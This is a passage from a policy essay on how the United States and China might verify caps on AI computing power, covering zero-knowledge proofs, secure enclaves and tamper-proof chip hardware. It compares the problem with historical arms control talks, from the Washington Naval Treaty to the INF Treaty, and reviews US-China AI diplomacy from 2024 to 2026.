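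A mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines this as a proof that convinces the other side that a claim is true but reveals nothing else about the hidden data. In one common type, the operator treats the training run as a long chain of small calculations, commits to all the intermediate numbers, and encodes them so that a single false step would cause errors in many places. The verifier asks for the values at a few random places. If they fit together, the whole chain is almost certainly correct. Random numbers mixed in beforehand keep these values from revealing anything about the run. The claim includes a maximum length for the chain, so the verifier learns that the run used fewer than, say, 10²⁴ operations, but not how many fewer or what the model can do.

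The drawback is that such proofs take a lot of computation to produce. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) call the extra computation "prohibitive" for large models, even for proving a single answer. A training run involves far more arithmetic than an answer. Cankaya includes such proofs only as a later option.

A proof that one run was small also doesn't rule out a bigger run on other chips. To rule that out, the operator has to account for nearly all the time on all its chips, and the verifier has to know that the list of chips is complete. A writer in Lawfare suggests that these techniques would let the United States and China verify a treaty without revealing their secrets. The techniques could protect the contents of training runs, but China also wants to keep the number, location and origin of its chips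 secret. Inspectors would learn much of that while confirming that the list was complete.

Cryptography could still help with a cap sooner than with a threshold. China could hand over one hash for each chip in its register, add hashes of blank entries to hide the total, and prove in zero knowledge that the number of real entries was below the cap. Counting a few million entries takes far less computation than training a model, so the proof should be manageable. Inspectors could then ask China to reveal a few randomly chosen entries and visit only those sites. They would still have to look for chips missing from the register, but they could check the registered total against the cap without seeing the whole list.

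### Hardware that vouches for what it ran

Some chips can already sign a statement of which code they ran, called an attestation. They do this using a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, which also keeps data encrypted so that even the chip's owner can't read it.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test on an H100. One organisation supplied a model and another supplied a biology dataset, and neither had to show its material to the other. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute went further by testing a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an enclave run by Google. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both parties approved the code before the encrypted test questions and model weights entered the enclave. Google's weights and the institute's questions stayed secret.

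These were tests of finished models by organisations that wanted to cooperate. Checking compliance with a training threshold would be harder because one run uses thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes current enclaves as more suitable for limited checks on a single chip than for verifying a full training run. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers it unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable at all.

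Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a more ambitious design. A secure processor would sit beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip could exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

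Each government would also need to trust that the other had not hidden a backdoor in the device, perhaps one that could shut down its chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests three ways to build this trust: international experts could review an existing design, the two sides could develop a new one together, or each side could make its own processor and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. Duplicate processors might raise the security hardware's share of the total cost from 5% to 10%. They would also need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps made of one enclosure inside another.

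Monitors would also have to watch production. If they took apart one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Existing chips without FlexHEGs would need separate registration and control, so China would still have to declare the chips it already has.

### Measuring how much a check gives away

Claims that a method protects privacy are more useful if someone measures how much information leaks. Daley wants a property he calls *filterability*, which means that the compliance result should be separable from everything else and the inspected state should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that recent research on minimal disclosure demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks. He gives no figures and cautions that success in such tasks does not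 establish that a whole inspection system would be safe from a hostile state.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a related system in which an AI model inside a secure enclave examines private code and answers an outsider's questions about it. A limit on questions keeps the total leak to about 80 bits a session, equivalent to the answers to about 80 yes-or-no questions. In tests, the system distinguished code that met the requirements from code that did not. One version sends some of the private material to an outside AI company, which a government would be unlikely to accept.

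Eighty bits would hold only about ten characters of text, far too little to copy a model. But any whole number up to 16 million fits in 24 bits, so a single session could reveal China's total number of chips. A limit of this kind protects American developers' secrets well because they are mostly large files, but many of China's secrets are short facts, such as a total, a location or the name of a supplier. To protect those, the agreement would also have to restrict which questions inspectors could ask.

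In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built a system that could help an inspected state check what private data leave a secure enclave. Before any data leave, the system records their exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. On an H100, this added about 0.5% to the time AI agents took to finish tasks. The system was designed for commercial services, and using it in a treaty would still require both governments to trust the enclave.

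### Mixed chips and unequal blind spots

Chinese companies use domestic, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips, so methods that depend on a particular chip suit them badly. The enclave tests used Nvidia hardware, whose signed statements could identify a smuggled chip. The United States would have to examine and trust any Chinese equivalent. For rented chips, the data centre's owner, which may be an American company, would probably run the checks.

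Network taps suit China better because they work with any chip and don't need its serial number. But the sealed computer has to repeat the original calculation, and chips of different designs can round numbers differently. The sealed computer may therefore need Huawei chips to check work done on Huawei chips.

Mixed hardware could also produce more false alarms. Cankaya warns that a failed check might come from a software fault or a random error, and recommends that the two governments agree in advance on steps for finding the cause, each revealing more than the last. If China's newer chips and less mature software caused more failed checks even when China was complying, China would have to reveal more than the United States under the same procedure.

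China has its own reason to want precise methods. Suppose each side could hide 6% of its compute, the best result that Kimpson and colleagues obtained. If the United States had 80 units and China had 10, the United States could hide nearly five units, about half of China's stock, while China could hide only 0.6. Because the same percentage lets the larger state hide more, China might reasonably ask for closer checks in the United States than it accepted at home.

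Trials could establish how much each method misses, how often it raises false alarms and how much it reveals. Daley recommends that the two countries begin such work before negotiating positions harden, perhaps with separate or unofficial exercises. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods later used to monitor the nuclear test ban. That work took two decades, and he thinks similar work on AI would need much shorter cycles.

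## Historical cases of arms talks between unequal powers

Even with better inspection methods, the United States and China would still have to agree on how much computing power each may keep. Governments have bargained over weapons from unequal positions before, with very different results. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States in 1922, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it and the Soviet Union could not even agree on what to do first.

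### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers at the core of a navy. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by proposing that all three stop building them for ten years and scrap many of those they had. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) sets out what each navy would give up. The ceilings in the table come from the final treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

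| Country | Tons to scrap under Hughes's proposal | Treaty ceiling on capital ships (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 583,375 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 448,928 | 315,000 |

The tonnage ceilings for the United States, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. The United States offered 45% of the tonnage to be scrapped. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* reported that fifteen unfinished ships made up 618,000 tons of the American offer. The government had already spent more than $330 million on them, and some were over 80% complete.

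The ratio depended on which ships the negotiators counted. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5. Hughes wanted to include the work already done on unfinished ships, which favoured the United States because it had fifteen such ships and Japan had seven. An AI treaty would involve a similar dispute over whether to count smuggled and rented chips.

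The American advantage was growing, and Britain feared that a longer race would leave it in third place. In the bargaining models, a leader whose advantage is growing has a reason to wait for better terms. But the ships were expensive and the American public wanted disarmament, so the lead would have lasted only as long as Congress kept paying for it. The American government saved money by scrapping battleships, but it has no comparable budgetary reason to give up data centres, which earn money and are mostly paid for by private companies.

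Japan's navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, where it would be fighting close to home. The US Navy had calculated much the same, so the American delegation insisted on 60%. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a 1936 meeting at which a State Department official read out minutes of the 1921 talks. According to the minutes, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the chief Japanese delegate, told Hughes that he believed Japan was entitled to 70% and asked for help in justifying 60% at home. He suggested that the United States stop fortifying Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii.

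Hughes agreed to consider this only as part of a complete settlement. The resulting clause, Article XIX, exempted Hawaii but froze fortifications and naval bases on Guam, in the Philippines and on other American islands in the Pacific. It also covered Hong Kong for Britain and Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups for Japan. Kato also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted Japan to scrap. In exchange, the United States completed two of its unfinished ships and Britain built two new ones.

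A critic in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) thought Japan had won "an unprecedented naval victory", because the exact ratio mattered much less than the bases. The American officers at the 1936 meeting thought their country had given up less. An army general called the Philippines indefensible, and the navy's representative pointed out that the United States had failed to fortify them in 38 years. Both views may be right, because the United States gave up little by promising not to build bases that Congress would probably never have paid for, but the promise was very valuable to Japan.

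The Washington Naval Treaty was possible because of distance. A fleet loses strength as it sails away from its bases, so 60% of the American tonnage might have been enough to defend Japan. Chips work equally well wherever they are, and it is hard to think of a concession like Article XIX's limits on Pacific bases that would make it safe for a state to accept 60% of its rival's computing power.

AI chips have more in common with the weapons the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty left out. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes did not propose a limit on naval aircraft, because navies could easily adapt commercial planes. He proposed total tonnage limits for cruisers and submarines, but the treaty limited only the size and guns of individual cruisers, and the powers began a new race to build cruisers.

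Kato had warned that the lower ratio would "rankle in the minds of the Japanese people". He overruled the naval officers who opposed it, but by 1930 their side was openly challenging the treaty. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system. A Japanese statement in *Full Security* (Papers Past) complained of an "inferior ratio" and asked for a common upper limit, set as low as possible. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, replied that nations were entitled to equal security, which did not require equal armaments when their defensive needs differed. The treaty expired at the end of 1936.

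### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, beginning with the supply of uranium. According to his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would wait until the system was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and shared its knowledge of how to make them. The plan would also have barred the great powers from using their vetoes in the UN Security Council to protect a violator.

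Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. He proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and then work out a system of control, according to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress.

The American and Soviet governments both faced a commitment problem, because each side's plan would have left the other exposed if the agreement collapsed halfway. The Baruch Plan could have let foreign officials survey Soviet uranium and take charge of Soviet plants while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own.

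The dispute covered who could run nuclear plants and how to punish violations, as well as whether to inspect before disarming. The American experts whose work Baruch's plan drew on thought inspection alone would fail, because peaceful and military nuclear work share most of their steps and inspectors would have to guess what each plant was for. If only the international authority could legally run such plants, any national plant would be an obvious violation. Baruch also wanted swift punishment, because he estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could make a bomb within twelve months.

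Gromyko told the commission in July that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. A Soviet complaint preserved by the National Library of New Zealand accused the United States of losing interest in inspection once Moscow had offered it. The accusation was unfair to the American experts, who had rejected reliance on inspection before the talks began.

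In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. OSTI's *International Control* describes the plan as dead by early 1947. It also notes that the Americans were demobilising while large Soviet forces remained in Europe, so Washington valued the bomb partly because it made up for US weakness on land.

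American officials had also disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. Two senior scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, expected a Soviet bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought twenty years more likely. A long monopoly would have made compromise less urgent, and Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes a growing belief among officials that the United States could keep its monopoly. Baruch came to think that America could insist on its terms because "we’ve got it and they haven’t". The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

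A more accurate forecast might not have saved the talks. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. If so, there was probably never a deal that both sides would have accepted.

When only the United States had atomic bombs, it and the Soviet Union had no ratio of weapons to negotiate. The Soviet Union could either build its own bombs or demand that the United States destroy all of its bombs. China already has a large stock of chips, so the United States could offer to let it keep them or have a larger share of a permitted total.

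### Open Skies and the concealment of Soviet weakness

Soviet leaders in the late 1940s also had weakness to hide. The congressional study quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who argued that these leaders saw Western ignorance of their country's condition as one of their greatest diplomatic assets. If foreigners had seen how much the country had to rebuild, they might have prompted "new and unwelcome thinking" in Washington.

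President Eisenhower challenged this secrecy at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. He proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air, an idea that became known as Open Skies. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded the reaction of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only help the two intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and would leave the weapons untouched.

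Khrushchev wanted Eisenhower to accept an earlier Soviet plan instead, which would station inspectors at places such as ports and airports to watch for troops moving forward. Those inspectors could have warned of an invasion without giving the Americans a general picture of Soviet forces. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower offered to accept the Soviet plan if Moscow accepted his, but Khrushchev did not reply. In October the United States offered to include its overseas bases, but a chronology published by ICAAD reports that the Soviet Union did not accept.

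Changing the terms did not change the Soviet position, which suggests that the Soviets objected mainly to exposure itself. Khrushchev also suspected a propaganda stunt. He had a sound military reason to refuse as well. The United States had far more long-range bombers and could attack more air bases, so photographs of those bases were more useful to it than to the Soviet Union.

Khrushchev boasted of missiles that he did not have in large numbers. American Heritage (1999), introducing an account of those years by his son Sergei, described Soviet superpower as "a carefully maintained illusion". The bluff led American politicians to believe in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, and this fear helped justify a large American build-up. That build-up was under way by the time President Kennedy received the 1961 intelligence estimates that, according to CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, showed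 the gap to be a myth.

In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were much stronger than Soviet ones. Many historians think Khrushchev placed missiles in Cuba the next year partly to offset this gap. The episode suggests that a lagging state has reason to fear others learning how far behind it is.

The United States photographed Soviet military sites without Soviet consent, using U-2 spy planes from 1956 and satellites from 1960. Missile launchers are visible from above, so these photographs could provide much of the information that Eisenhower had wanted to obtain through a treaty permitting aerial inspection. Satellite photographs cannot provide the same information about chips inside a data centre.

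### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismograph readings did not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. As Daley recounts, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven.

The two figures differed less in practice than they seem to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that instruments recorded 70 suspicious tremors in a year and four were secret tests. Inspecting the sites of seven of these tremors, chosen at random, would have a 35% chance of finding at least one test, and inspecting three would have a 16% chance, so neither would come close to guaranteeing detection. Daley treats both figures as political judgments and notes that the two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures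 and treaty language.

During the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, but this gap affected the talks less than Soviet fear of spying did. A complete test ban would have made it harder for the side with less advanced weapon designs to catch up. Khrushchev was still willing to discuss one, but the talks stalled over access for inspectors.

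The governments reached a deal by dropping the ban on underground tests, which would have required inspectors. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both continued testing underground. The treaty did not narrow the gap in weapons, and China, which was preparing its own first test, denounced it as a fraud designed to protect the existing nuclear powers.

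An atmospheric nuclear explosion releases radioactive debris that drifts across borders, but a forbidden training run leaves no such trace. Negotiators would therefore find it much harder to separate an easily monitored part of a training threshold from the rest.

### SALT I and the demand for equal numbers

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was adding long-range missiles quickly while the United States had stopped increasing its total. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in May 1972 that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union more missiles but did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both.

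| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union | Did the agreement limit them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 | Yes |
| Missiles on submarines | 656 | 740 | Yes |
| Total missiles | 1,710 | 2,358 | Yes |
| Long-range bombers | about 450 | about 150 | No |
| Strategic warheads | about 5,700 | about 2,500 | No |

Each side could replace some old land-based missiles with new ones on submarines, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, without raising its total. The agreement limited land-based missiles by banning both sides from starting new launchers, and its text gave no figure for them. The 1,618 was an American count, because the Soviet delegation had supplied no figure. Each side checked the other's compliance with satellites and other means of observation from outside, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. The Soviet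 Union could therefore accept a limit without opening its bases or even publishing its numbers.

American negotiators could reasonably argue that the agreement favoured neither side. But Senator Henry Jackson objected to the lower American totals, and in September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 for his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in 1974 to equal limits of 2,400 missiles and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads.

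The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept equal limits for both sides and would have lowered them to 2,250 missiles and bombers each. The United States declared 2,283 at the signing and the Soviet Union declared 2,504, so the Soviet Union would have had to remove about 250 and the United States about 30. The Senate never approved the treaty. But by 1979 the Soviet Union had begun to exchange official figures with the United States, a sharp break with its earlier secrecy. The two were roughly equal by then, which fits the idea that states accept exposure more easily when they are no longer weak.

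In the arms talks that produced the 1972 SALT I agreements, negotiators could balance the Soviet lead in missiles against the American lead in bombers and warheads. The United States leads China in both chips owned and chips added each year. A treaty that counted only chips would show an American advantage on both measures, so China would have to seek compensation outside compute, perhaps in electricity supply or critical minerals.

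Nuclear weapons also made inequality easier to tolerate, because a state that could already destroy its rival after suffering an attack gained little from another hundred missiles. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race might offer no comparable reason for restraint if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly.

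### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union gave up more because it had more of these missiles and both states had agreed to keep none.

The Soviet Union had refused the same outcome six years earlier. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel a planned missile deployment in Western Europe if Moscow dismantled the missiles it had already aimed there. The Soviet Union would have had to give up existing missiles to stop a deployment that had not yet begun. When the first American missiles arrived in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out.

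The Soviets returned to the talks in 1985, when trading away missiles with the United States had become more attractive to them. The American Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, while Soviet missiles in the same class could not reach the American mainland. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power that year, gave up more missiles than the United States did in order to remove what his military regarded as the more dangerous threat. The American deployment was only part of the reason for the change, since Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons and his government accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

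This case offers some hope for a lagging state that wants parity, because it suggests that the leading state may give up a numerical advantage to get rid of a capability that it badly wants removed. It also suggests that the lagging state may have to build that capability first. China could respond to the American lead by developing a capability that frightens Washington, though the years between 1981 and 1987 were dangerous.

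Both governments could abolish this class of missile because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and their economies had no use for it. Neither the United States nor China could abolish its AI chips, which also run search engines, hospitals' software and factories. Any equal limit would have to be above zero, and Washington and Beijing would have to argue about the number. The missiles were also easier to remove for good, because crews burned, crushed or blew up the missiles in front of inspectors, while a switched-off data centre could start again within days.

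The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. American officials also complained that the treaty had never bound China. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missile force would have violated the treaty if China had joined.

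### China's refusal of nuclear limits

In January 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and about 4,300 in the Russian one. China has argued for years that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it joins any negotiation on the size of nuclear arsenals.

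In 2020, the Trump administration pressed China to join nuclear arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that China would be happy to join the next day if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. By 2025 estimates, the United States would have to cut its arsenal by more than four-fifths to do so. Fu could be confident that Washington would refuse, so his offer is weak evidence that China would accept inspections in return for parity. It does suggest that China finds a low, equal limit easier to defend in public than a freeze at existing levels.

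China also rejects most transparency about the number and location of its nuclear weapons. Its officials say that openness about intentions matters more, and point to China's 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese experts also argue that secrecy partly makes up for small numbers. A small force deters an attack only if some of it would survive, and an enemy that knew how many missiles there were and where to find them could hope to destroy them all.

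The United States and China held a rare meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China suspended further talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and President Trump wanted a new agreement that would include China. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that China's forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia and that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage.

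Having fewer weapons may not fully explain why China refuses arms limits. China also showed no interest in limiting land-based intermediate-range missiles, the class that the INF Treaty banned, even though it had a large lead in them. A state can resist limits on weapons in which it trails and on those in which it leads, giving whichever reason suits its position. A general reluctance to accept constraints would explain both refusals.

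A more hopeful case is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996 after conducting 45 tests, when the United States had conducted more than a thousand. The ban was the same for everyone, but it preserved a large American advantage in knowledge. China also accepted the possibility of on-site inspections, although it argued for making them hard to approve, and the final text requires 30 votes on a 51-member council to approve one. China had finished its last series of tests two months before signing, so it may already have had the designs it needed. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it is not in force.

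China has also agreed to give Russia advance notice of ballistic missile launches, and it notified the United States before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Such notices reduce the risk that a launch will be mistaken for an attack, and they reveal almost nothing about the size of the arsenal.

Meanwhile, China has been narrowing the gap by building more warheads. The Stockholm institute estimates that the American stockpile was about twelve times the size of China's in 2020 and six times its size in 2025. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China had less reason to negotiate early because it could expect a stronger position later. By contrast, the American lead in AI chips is growing, so waiting to negotiate over AI could leave China with worse terms.

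Nuclear deterrence also gives a small arsenal a value that a small stock of chips may lack. A few dozen surviving warheads could destroy an enemy's largest cities, so China could feel reasonably safe with a twelfth as many warheads as the United States. Nobody has identified an amount of compute that would provide similar security. Secrecy is also less useful for compute, because China can move missiles on trucks but cannot move a large data centre. China's refusal to count warheads therefore does not settle what it would do about chips.

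### Inequality traded away, written in or left in place

The Washington treaty appears twice in this table because Britain and Japan came to it with different problems.

| Result | Case | The inequality | What closed the gap or kept it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded away | Washington treaty, United States and Britain | Britain had more ships afloat and the United States was building more | Equal ceilings |
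| Traded away | INF Treaty | 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American | Both sides went to zero |
| Written into the treaty | Washington treaty, United States and Japan | Five to three in capital ships | A freeze on Pacific bases made the gap acceptable until Japan left |
| Written into the treaty | SALT I | 2,358 Soviet missiles and 1,710 American | American leads in bombers and warheads offset the gap for five years |
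| Blocked agreement | Baruch Plan | American monopoly | The Soviet Union built its own bomb |
| Blocked agreement | Open Skies | More American bombers and much more Soviet secrecy | Spy planes and satellites ended some of the secrecy |
| Blocked agreement | Complete test ban, 1963 | About 28,000 American warheads and 4,000 Soviet | The final treaty left the gap alone |
| Blocked agreement | Nuclear limits on China | About 3,700 American warheads and 600 Chinese | China is building more |

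The complete test ban is the weakest fit among these cases, because its failure had more to do with access than with the number of warheads. The Open Skies dispute was also partly about access. In both cases, though, the Soviet Union was the weaker side and was being asked to admit observers. The Washington treaty and SALT I didn't require this, because governments could follow shipbuilding and missile construction from outside. Only the INF Treaty combined unequal reductions with intrusive inspections, and by then Gorbachev had changed his mind about what harm inspectors could do.

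Countries have agreed to unequal arms limits, but those limits were hard to sustain. Japan demanded a common ceiling twelve years after accepting a lower naval ratio, and within four months of SALT I, the US Senate demanded equal totals. Both countries had received compensation for their lower limits, but critics could explain the lower number more easily than defenders could explain the compensation. A Chinese government that accepted a lower limit on its stock of chips would face the same complaint, probably for as long as the treaty lasted.

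## The diplomatic record on frontier AI and chips, 2024 to 2026

In the AI talks they have made public since 2024, neither the United States nor China appears to have proposed a cap on computing power or asked to inspect the other's data centres. The talks have produced a dialogue about risks and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Washington has continued to restrict the chips that China can buy or rent. Beijing has objected, but has also been slow to buy the American chips it is allowed to have. Nobody has directly tested whether the leading state would refuse parity or the lagging state would refuse inspectors, but what each has asked for and held back gives some idea of how they would respond.

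### Geneva and the plans of 2025

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A Chinese commentary, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), describes the meeting as professional and constructive, and lists its subjects as technical risks, global governance and each side's other concerns. According to an American participant, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing's diplomats complained about chip controls. If so, the Americans wanted to discuss what AI might do and the Chinese wanted to discuss access to hardware. China was objecting to the compute gap, but it wanted more chips for itself rather than a cap on American ones.

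In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump returned to office two months later, and according to Fudan University, a second round of AI talks never reached the agenda.

The new administration treated AI mainly as a race. Dodge and Hochberg recall that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. In May the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports two days before it was due to take effect. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. The plan also suggested using location features in advanced chips to check that none had reached countries of concern. Such checks would give Washington a limited form of inspection without a treaty.

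A few days later Premier Li Qiang opened a conference in Shanghai by presenting a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see the organisation as Beijing's attempt to set the rules and challenge the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded. The Chinese proposals they list cover international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, but include no ceiling on models or data centres. Technology sharing, like lifting the chip controls, would narrow the gap in computing power by giving the lagging state more.

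### The case that limits would cost the leader most

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any treaty partly because they expect unequal enforcement. They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not, so a limit that was equal on paper would restrict only the country that was ahead. As precedents they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other powers knew about and left unpunished, and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They add that the side that complies also loses knowledge, because it stops studying the weapons it has given up while the cheater continues.

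The article also draws on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that adversaries cannot agree on arms limits that matter, because their political aims conflict. It gives his book only one sentence, in a part that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote, according to the article's own footnote.

If Gray is right, talks would fail even if China had as many chips as the United States, so his argument is little help in judging the effect of unequal computing power. It is also hard to reconcile with the Washington Naval Treaty and the INF Treaty, which both led rivals to destroy weapons they valued. A defender of Gray could reply that Japan left the naval treaty once its aims hardened, and that the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty when its leaders were losing interest in competing with the United States.

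Dodge and Hochberg propose denying China chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools instead of negotiating a treaty. To enforce this, American officials would have to know where chips go and who uses them. Inspectors would need much of the same information to check a cap on computing capacity. The article's examples of smuggling and rented access are therefore evidence against both denial and a cap.

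The two also differ from the bargaining models on what to do with a temporary lead. They cite estimates that the West will keep its hold on key AI inputs for five to ten years, and conclude that the United States should use that time to move as fast as possible. In the models, a leader that expects its advantage to fade has reason to agree on terms while it is still ahead.

China's public requests are a partial test of the claim that it wants arms control in order to slow the United States. Beijing has mostly asked for technology, market access and rules on safety, whereas a government with that aim might be expected to demand limits on American models or data centres. It may not have demanded them because it expected a refusal, or because a cap would also limit China's own growth and bring inspectors into its data centres.

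### Three summits and their differing accounts

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their governments described each meeting differently.

| Meeting | American account of AI | Chinese account of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The fact sheet left it out, but Treasury Secretary Bessent announced a coming protocol on television | The leaders agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue |
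| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions | Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

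The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit listed an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm exports, but nothing about AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the AI dialogue on 19 May, four days after Trump's visit ended.

Bessent had already told CNBC that the two countries would work on a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. According to Fudan University, he said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", and called keeping that lead "of utmost importance". Such a protocol avoids both predicted objections, because it neither takes computing power from the leading state nor requires the lagging state to open its data centres to inspection.

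In DigiChina's expert forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society thinks that concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, gives China a real incentive to support rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. Chinese officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for restricting China's access, she says. They then began to worry that American companies could build such tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. But Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so Lee expects it to pursue both safeguards and faster development.

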